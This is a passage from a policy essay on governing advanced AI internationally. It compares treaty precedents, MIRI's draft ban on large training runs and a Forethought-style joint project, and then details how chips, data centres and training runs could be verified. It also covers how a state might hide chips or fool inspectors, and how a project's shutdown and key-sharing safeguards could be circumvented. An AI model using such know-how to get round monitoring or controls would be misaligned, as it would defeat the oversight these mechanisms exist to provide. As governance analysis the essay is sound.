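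The rule that humans must control nuclear use is the furthest along, because Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024. Russia may be harder to include because it reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders if an attack has killed the country's leaders. The states would have to agree on whether Perimeter may automatically send a launch order that a person approved in advance.

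Governments that punish bad news find it harder to accept a duty to report accidents, but they can learn to accept one. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, countries from both Cold War blocs adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Reporting is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar exception for military AI would make a rule on reporting AI incidents easier for states to accept, but would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

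Limits on repression are harder to agree on because they could require a government to give up tools that keep it in power. China's leaders are very unlikely to accept a ban on using AI to censor the internet or track dissidents. A strict ban on mass surveillance would also trouble Western intelligence agencies.

Narrower limits have a better chance of being accepted. The United States, China and Russia have all joined the Genocide Convention, so a ban on using AI for mass killing would add little to what they have already promised. A ban on AI operations against exiles living abroad would rest on the respect for borders that all three say they support. Either rule might still fail in practice, and both would leave most repression untouched.

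Safety cooperation could make repression easier, because methods that keep an AI system obedient to its operators would also make it a more reliable tool for secret police. Democracies could withhold these methods, but that would raise the chance that an authoritarian state loses control of a system that endangers everyone.

The Chinese and US governments both want AI systems to refuse to help terrorists make biological weapons, so they could agree on a short list of tasks that AI systems must not help with. Each could set its own rules for the rest, since a common code for what AIs may say looks impossible. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", while the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from imposing an equivalent requirement on private companies.

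States with different values would still have to deal with speech that crosses borders. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Gray praises Singapore, which he says lets people practise any religion but forbids them to seek converts. A similar rule for AI would let each country govern its own systems but forbid AI campaigns to change the beliefs of another country's citizens. Both sides might accept a ban on covert campaigns that use fake identities. They would probably disagree about an ordinary American chatbot that answers a Chinese student's question about Tiananmen Square, which Washington would call free speech and Beijing might call interference.

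### Setting a dispute aside

The Antarctic Treaty shows how rivals can agree on rules without settling who is right. Seven of its twelve original signatories claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. Other countries recognise none of them, while the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) froze the dispute over territorial claims. A state that joins does not give up its own claim or accept anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. Having set the dispute aside, the signatories banned military activity and nuclear explosions and opened every station to inspection at any time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to these terms in 1959, during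 the Cold War.

An AI agreement could include a similar clause, stating that joining does not imply approval of any member's political system and that members keep their objections to each other's conduct. Signing would then not commit the United States to approving of one-party rule or China to accepting Western views on human rights.

Antarctica was an easier case because hardly anyone lived there and no government depended on it, so the signatories gave up little by opening it to inspectors. Leaving the territorial claims unresolved also harms nobody, whereas political prisoners would stay in jail if states set aside their disputes about rights.

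Adding new rules to the Antarctic Treaty system has also become hard, because every member with decision-making rights must approve them. Opinio Juris' *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026) explains that any of those members can stop another state from gaining the same rights. Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* reports that meetings continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, but many delegates had instructions to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, and members failed to agree with China about emperor penguins. A later ban on mining becomes open to review in 2048, and ICAS's *The Antarctic Deadlock* warns that this could reopen the argument over resources. Slow change is tolerable in Antarctica, but an AI rule that nobody could update might be useless within a year.

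### Trading across values

States that cannot set a dispute aside may be able to trade. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" if it leaves people with different moral views each thinking that the world is better or that their duties are better met. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that such deals can turn a contest that one side must lose into one where both gain.

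Suppose a liberal bloc objects to an authoritarian state selling surveillance systems abroad, and the state objects to the bloc aiming AI persuasion at the state's citizens. Each side would lose 3 units of value by stopping its own practice and gain 8 if the other side stopped. If both stop, each gains 5 overall, and neither has to admit that it was wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains from trade where two sides care about different things. In an extreme example, people who want a comfortable, familiar utopia could have the Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies within reach. Trade is harder between people who want to use the same thing in different ways. Worshippers of two different gods may have less to offer each other than either group has to offer an environmentalist. Taiwan is one of these harder disputes,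 because Beijing and Taipei both want to govern the same island.

They also think superintelligence could make trade easier by finding more deals and enforcing contracts so that nobody could break them. That would help little with the first agreements, which states would have to make before such a system existed.

Threats are a more serious problem. A government that knows others will pay to prevent something has a reason to threaten to do it. Between the 1960s and 1989, West Germany bought the freedom of more than 33,000 East German political prisoners, mostly with goods. The trade also supported the regime that had jailed them, and critics feared that it encouraged more arrests. In the example above, the authoritarian state could start selling surveillance systems just so that the bloc would pay it to stop.

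An AI-equipped state could make far worse threats and might carry some of them out. If preventing terrible outcomes matters more than creating good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the benefits of trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could end up "worse than nothing". MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

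MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that bargaining could be easier before people become enormously rich. Today a modest share of future wealth would satisfy most people's wants, but very rich people may want ever more, and one person's gain would then be another's loss. This is a reason to reach an early agreement on how to share AI's benefits.

But an early deal could lock in bad choices. Its terms would reflect who held power at the time, and if only a few people did, the deal would probably represent only a few moral views. During the transition, leaders may still not know whether AI systems can suffer, or what their own citizens would want after living with superintelligence for a decade. They could promise every country a share of the new wealth without dividing up the planets or permanently deciding the legal status of digital minds.

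### The people a truce would leave behind

The main moral objection to coexistence is that it protects governments rather than people. A Uyghur prisoner gains little from a treaty that lets the United States and China keep disagreeing about her rights. Philosophers who start from the equal rights of every person want liberal states to gradually push all other societies towards liberal democracy. Rawls replies that this assumes only liberal societies are acceptable. His reply works for what he calls decent societies, which are not liberal but respect basic human rights, but not for a society that holds large numbers of people in prison camps.

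Rawls supports intervention in grave cases. He imagines a society like the Aztecs that is harmless to its neighbours but enslaves and sacrifices members of its own lower class. If sanctions failed, he would accept the use of force. But his imaginary society has no nuclear weapons. China and Russia do, and an attempt to free their citizens by force could kill more of them than their governments ever have. Gray argues that toppling a tyranny may start a civil war, and that neither peace nor justice always takes priority.

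The bloc might also abuse its power. Rawls admits that real democracies, with their injustices and powerful economic interests, often intervene covertly in weaker countries. In 1953, for example, the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had nationalised a British oil company. A bloc with superintelligence could intervene this way far more easily, and no outside power could restrain it.

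States can coexist without staying silent about human rights. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union won acceptance of Europe's post-war borders and promised in return to respect human rights. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then quoted the promise to their own governments. The Soviet authorities jailed many of them, but the two blocs did not go to war before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

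AI weakens this precedent. The hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. A government that had replaced its soldiers with AI would not run that risk, so patience is a much riskier policy now than it was in 1975.

An authoritarian government that fears losing control of AI could agree to a safety rule that keeps people in charge of its weapons, including those it uses at home. The rule would also keep the government dependent on soldiers who could refuse to fire.

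## How a shared governing body could be built and make decisions

Even if states agree on a simple rule that people must control AI, questions will soon arise that no treaty could have settled in advance. Engineers may invent a training method that the rule does not mention, or rival governments may disagree about how strict a limit should be. Negotiating every change from scratch might take longer than a generation of AI systems lasts. A standing governing body would be faster, as long as its members accept decisions that go against them.

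### The Baruch Plan

One far-reaching design for such a body dates from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium and owned or managed every atomic plant that could threaten world security. Governments and companies could have run safer facilities, such as research reactors, under its licence.

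Under Baruch's plan, only the authority could have done research on atomic explosives. Baruch reasoned that it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse by others. Its monopoly on dangerous plants would also have made inspection simpler. Inspectors struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one, but they would not have needed to, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would have been illegal. Baruch wanted the authority to recruit competent staff from many countries and to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

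Baruch's most disputed proposal was to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks before setting up controls. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. Moscow later offered to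 let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

Moscow also objected to the voting rule. The authority would have decided by majority, and the United States held the majority (Nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). That December, the 12-member commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected that removing the veto violated the UN Charter (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where Moscow still had its veto.

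Fairer votes and a different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Still, Beijing would have both of Moscow's complaints about an AI authority designed the same way, since America's friends would have most of the votes and America would keep its lead until the last step.

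### The bargain behind the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, asks much less of its members. States that accept its help with nuclear power, medicine or research promise not to use that help for weapons, and let inspectors check. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that 82 states took part in the conference on the agency's statute and all supported the final text. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons went further, agreeing not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate disarmament, as France and China did when they joined in 1992.

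The IAEA's statute gives each member one vote in the General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency. The outgoing board fills 13 of the seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. No governor has a veto. Great powers can tolerate losing a vote on the board because it cannot impose serious penalties. It reports violations to the Security Council, where those powers do have vetoes.

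Members have argued over board seats from the start. VCDNP (2026), a study from a Vienna disarmament centre, traces the disputes through two expansions and many proposals in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1999 the conference approved a further expansion to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few members had ratified it. A council that governed AI would have to settle its membership much faster.

A bargain like the IAEA's would suit countries that want AI but do not build the most advanced systems. It would do little to restrain the countries that do build them, since the five nuclear powers kept their arsenals under the original. An AI body that exempted the United States and China in the same way would leave almost all of the danger unaddressed.

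### Voting by investment in Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat, an international satellite communications business, as its model. The United States could have built a network alone in the early 1960s, but it chose an international one, partly to win friends in developing countries and partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. In August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat.

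Members paid for the network in proportion to how much they expected to use it, and their votes followed the same shares. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. If members still disagreed about a budget or a launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

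The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. They also required COMSAT, an American company, to hand over management of the network. Votes on the new board still depended on investment, which depended on use of the network, according to the text published by Japan's space agency, JAXA. Every country had one vote in a separate assembly.

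The United States had given up later influence in return for control over the early choices, such as which type of satellite to build. Its partners could trust the promise to renegotiate because the United States could not ignore them just because it had a satellite network, but it might be able to if it had superintelligence. The Soviet Union could also stay out and start its own small network in 1971 without endangering anyone, but a rival superintelligence project could endanger everyone.

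### A council of two

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which could last for decades.

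The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs. It sets these limits:

- It bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Below those bans but above 10²² FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and either can refuse.
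- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no approval.

The ban would already have applied to leading models when MIRI wrote the draft. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train larger ones.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. This threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

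The draft restricts research too, because better methods let developers build more capable AI with the same computing power. The restrictions cover work that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that could let developers avoid monitoring, and improvements to AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. Officials would decide which restricted projects may continue under supervision and which must stop.

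An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. The council would set policy and the budget, which its members would fund. It would also appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. This body would track chips, coordinate inspections, classify research and keep a list of permitted training methods. Its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

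States would join mainly to keep their AI chips. Normally, only members could buy more. Even members would need the council's unanimous approval to get chipmaking machines, because a state might build up a chip industry and then leave. Taiwan could follow the rules without becoming a member, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Other members could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States give up its clusters, which hold most of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which Washington and Beijing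 could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. If that worked, neither could leave and rebuild quickly, and the body would be closer to a singleton.

The draft also restores the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each could still investigate with its own spies and satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better voting rule, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Neither the country asking for the inspection nor the country under suspicion takes part in that vote.

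### A joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would build superintelligence for states, rather than stop them from building it as MIRI's body would. Supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and each has one vote on its council. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, whereas a laboratory building superintelligence would have to keep its most important results secret.

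In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a ban on everyone else. MAGIC would have the same advantage as Baruch's authority, since any large training run outside it would be a violation whatever its purpose. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) instead proposes that the two leading powers back a single laboratory, which would remove their main reason to race.

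A more detailed plan leaves China out of the founding group. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively adapts Intelsat to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that keep the project's basic rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. China and large companies could buy shares, but the companies would have no votes.

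Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire existing AI companies to do the work. Other developers in member countries would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1,000 times the limit in MIRI's ban.

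MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. China might respond by speeding up its own work, which would leave the project less time to be careful.

The treaty would also put off settling permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI arrives. Washington might no longer need its partners by that point, so they would be wise to settle those terms before then.

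### A club that trades access for safeguards

A club could begin without a shared laboratory or council. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI much as President Eisenhower used America's nuclear lead in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. Their control of the chip supply would let them do this.

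A club would be quick to start because each government would decide for itself. That independence would also give a veto to any country that controls an essential product. The Netherlands, for example, could block or allow sales of ASML's machines regardless of what its partners wanted. Because China would have no say in the rules, a club could restrict its purchases but could not get it to agree to limits on what it builds.

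The United States has already tried to set such terms alone. The short-lived Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to India sorted all countries into three groups and put almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A treaty would have been harder to drop, so an American election would have been less of a risk to countries that had changed their laws to meet its terms.

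Access to AI can bring together states that otherwise avoid each other. Israel and Qatar have no diplomatic relations, but Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that both belong to the same American-led AI framework. States that join on such terms usually have to accept limits. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States in computing power.

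| Design | Members and votes | Main powers | Staff | Reason to join | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | UN members; majority vote, no veto on penalties | Own dangerous plants, license others | International experts | Atomic energy and an end to the US monopoly | No terms in Baruch's speech |
| IAEA | Open to all; one vote each, 35-seat board | Inspect and assist | International officials | Nuclear technology | By notice |
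| Intelsat (1964) | US and allies first; votes by investment | Run a satellite network | A US company | Service, profits and technical data | By notice |
| MIRI draft | Open to all; US and China decide by consensus | Ban training, track chips, restrict research | Technical body, US and Chinese inspectors | Access to chips | 12 months' notice and loss of chips |
| Forethought's project | Nine founders; votes by investment | Build AGI, limit others | AI companies under contract | Profits, chips and a vote | No terms yet |
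| Chips for Peace | US and democratic allies; each decides for itself | Regulate at home, control exports | National regulators | Chips and AI benefits | Loss of supplies |

### One request under three voting rules

Suppose 100 states have banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the United States asks to raise the limit tenfold, saying its companies have found better safety methods. China does not trust the tests, which those companies designed. Eight American allies support the request. Sixty states with little AI of their own will support it if they get free use of the new models, and the other 30 side with China.

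If the United States and China must both consent, China blocks the request by itself, even though 69 states are in favour. The United States must then accept the old limit or leave. If the two powers had agreed, the other 98 states could not have stopped them, even if they all thought the new limit was dangerous.

Under weighted voting with Forethought's shares, by contrast, the United States and its eight allies have 67% of the votes, just above the two-thirds they need. China cannot block the request, even if it has bought all the shares on sale, so it would probably leave, or would never have joined. But any ally with more than a third of one per cent of the votes can block the request, unless the United States finds support elsewhere.

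The balance of votes also depends on who buys the shares. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. The United States would then have at least 67.5% of the votes and could reach a two-thirds majority alone. Its allies would have to rely on the separate rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

If each state has one vote and a request needs two-thirds to pass, the sixty states decide the outcome. If Washington promises them the new models, the request passes by 69 votes to 31 and China is outvoted. If Washington refuses, the request fails because of states that own very few of the world's chips. Either power might leave after such a defeat, and without the United States and its data centres, the body would have little left to govern.

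Of the three rules, Washington and Beijing are most likely to accept two-power consent. Either can wreck the agreement by leaving, so a formal veto gives them little power they don't already have. The other two rules suit groups whose members do not fear each other, such as the Western bloc, or decisions that the great powers can accept losing.

### A voice for everyone else

A body run by two states would still ask all the others to obey its rules. Under the MIRI draft, the council could invite other members to its debates, each member would send a representative to the division that classifies research, and a conference of all members would meet every three years. Members outside the council would have no vote on the limits. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he thinks a small group may be the only feasible start.

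Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, members that cannot reach consensus on tightening a limit can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. An AI body could similarly require approval from the United States, China and a majority of the other members to loosen a limit. The other members could then stop the two powers from taking new risks with everyone's safety, but could not force either power to accept a weaker limit.

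Sharing the benefits would give these states another reason to join. Forethought's plan would divide half of its 10% share equally among countries and the other half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each country $263 million. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would get about $26,000 a person from that half alone, while Ethiopia, with about 135 million, would get about $8 a person from both halves. Large poor countries would gain more if the project divided the whole share by population or offered them cheap use of its models.

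### When the two powers disagree

During a deadlock, the world would become less safe as developers learned to build more capable AI within the same computing limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a developer staying within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could build what had once taken nine times as much computing power. The draft's research restrictions should slow these efficiency gains, though they would probably not stop them everywhere.

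The 30-day rule in the MIRI draft makes deadlock riskier. If the head of the technical body lowered a limit after an alarming discovery, either the United States or China could restore the old limit after 30 days by withholding approval. It would be safer to keep the lower limit until both countries agreed to lift it. The limit could also fall every year unless both agreed that research had slowed. Deadlock would then make the rules stricter, which would give each government a reason to keep talking.

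This would give the technical body's head a lot of power over two nuclear-armed states, so they might refuse to sign. They could require a panel of scientists, some chosen by each side, to confirm every emergency cut within a few days. Another way out of a deadlock is a rule like Intelsat's, which let a smaller group approve urgent business after 60 days. Such a rule would be sensible for budgets and appointments, but not for raising a limit on training.

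### When they agree too well

The two leaders might also run the body for their own benefit. Under the MIRI draft, they could deny every potential competitor chip-making machines, and neither would have to accept an inspection it disliked. The technical body could allow training above the ban's threshold for purposes its head considered safe, unless the council objected, so Washington and Beijing could quietly approve generous exceptions for each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, because Washington, London and Moscow promised in it more than 50 years ago to negotiate disarmament, and all three still have nuclear weapons.

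Countries that supply the chip industry are in the best position to prevent this. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could refuse to support the agreement unless they get council seats. Every extra veto makes deadlock more likely, so their consent might be required only for exceptions and for loosening the rules. The body could also let each exception expire after a year and publish it, so that states without seats would at least know what the leaders had allowed themselves.

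### Limiting the body's own power

The danger posed by a shared governing body depends partly on how AGI changes the world. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes the possibility that competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. A joint laboratory would then be a large and important company. But if its lead kept growing, the people running it could become more powerful than the states that founded it.

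As safeguards under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut its data centres down. The project would encrypt its models and, if technically possible, split them among the founders so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. The treaty would also forbid training the AI to be loyal to one country or person.

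These safeguards protect a stored model better than one in use. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might not need the other founders' keys. It could also try to disable the shutdown system first. If each founder can shut the project down alone, any one can threaten to do so to get its way. Requiring three founders to act together would prevent such threats, but would slow the response to a coup.

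*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests checks inside the organisation. They were designed for a project under the US government, but most would also suit an international one. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse new training runs. Auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and engineers could trigger an emergency pause without waiting for their superiors. Staff could object to decisions anonymously through a representative. For urgent warnings, the paper cites an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

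A body that only enforces limits would be less dangerous, because anyone who seized it would not gain a superintelligence, but it could still become powerful. The MIRI draft allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely, and whoever controlled that system could shut down much of a country's AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. States could reduce the risk from such a body by assigning data centre inspections and shutdowns to different officials, and by requiring several governments to approve any shutdown.

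## Checking compliance without trust

Any governing body would need to know where each member's AI chips are, what the chips are doing, what the member's models can do, and who is doing its research. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects. Nobody can yet measure everything a model can do, not even the company that built it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible agreements by whether states could verify them now or only after five years of serious work. States could already verify a deal to pool computing power for a joint project. They could not yet verify rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, but probably could within five years. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would stay hard to verify even then, because armed forces would have to let rivals examine their equipment. The paper makes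 deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, but five years could be longer than the transition itself.

### Why chips come first

Building a model takes data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and carry across a border, but chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins memory to processor. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

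Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could be traced with more work, but that about a million chips would still be untraced. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would fill 12 sites the size of Huawei's at Horinger.

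Negotiators would also have to decide which chips an agreement should cover. Harack and colleagues warn that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting gaming cards would make the agreement much easier to run but leave some AI work outside the rules.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

An agreement would probably begin with each state declaring its chips and data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that even false declarations help, because detailed false claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. To disprove a national total, a rival has to find most of the state's chips, but if the state declares a number for every building, visiting one building may be enough.

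Satellites can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission, but they work well only for large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

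Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public test. But the estimate of 10,000 chips assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a state hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger number would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records have similar limits and would also produce false alarms. The world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would visit 100 to 300 sites that had broken no rules.

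A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which is at the edge of what satellites can reliably find, could match the computation used to train most Claude models released in 2026. At the speed implied by MIRI's draft treaty, the site would exceed the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has disclosed that most of those Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

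For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. If no new chips can leave the tracking system, inspectors only have to find those a state hid before the agreement began, and those chips would gradually wear out.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Inspectors could start work at a declared site within a year using old-fashioned methods. They would count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and watch the exits. They could examine a random sample rather than every chip. If an operator had replaced 1% of its chips with dummies, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. The IAEA aims for a similar 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared sites.

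Counting chips shows that they are present, but not what they are being used for. A data centre training a banned model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors could rule out banned training by having the chips switched off, but then nobody could use them.

Limiting the network between chips is a less drastic option. During training, chips constantly send each other large sets of corrections to the model, while a chip answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The groups could still serve customers but would be too isolated to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. However, the limits might block permitted services that handle images or video, and they would fail if developers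 found ways to train with much less communication.

Inspectors can also re-run samples of declared work. The operator logs every job, and inspectors choose some at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If 10% of the entries were false, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Re-running jobs requires access to code and models, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

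The operator must also show that the verified jobs leave too little chip time for a forbidden one. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training to 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip-hours. Even if only 1% went unaccounted for each month, that would be enough for a violation after four months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of the unaccounted hours.

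### Devices that watch the chips

Special hardware could do some compliance checks automatically. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop the devices and another year to make them and fit them to existing chips.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices that record traffic on network cables, which they think might take only several months of focused work to develop. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that a determined state could get round such devices until researchers solve several open problems, and they think the best versions would need redesigned hardware. The estimate of several months is therefore best read as the time needed to build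 a first version, and a version that Washington and Beijing would trust would probably take longer.

Functions built into the chips themselves could reveal the most, but they would take longer to introduce because new chips would take years to replace old ones. One proposed function lets a chip prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The proof fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in another device. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American design contained no hidden functions.

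Cryptography may ease the conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme in which equipment at a data centre produces a short digital fingerprint of each piece of data. The fingerprint does not reveal the data but would expose any later change to it. The operator then brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check the data against the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

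The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already shown that several parties can run tests on private data without revealing it to one another. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks this technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts that it would withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

### What insiders know

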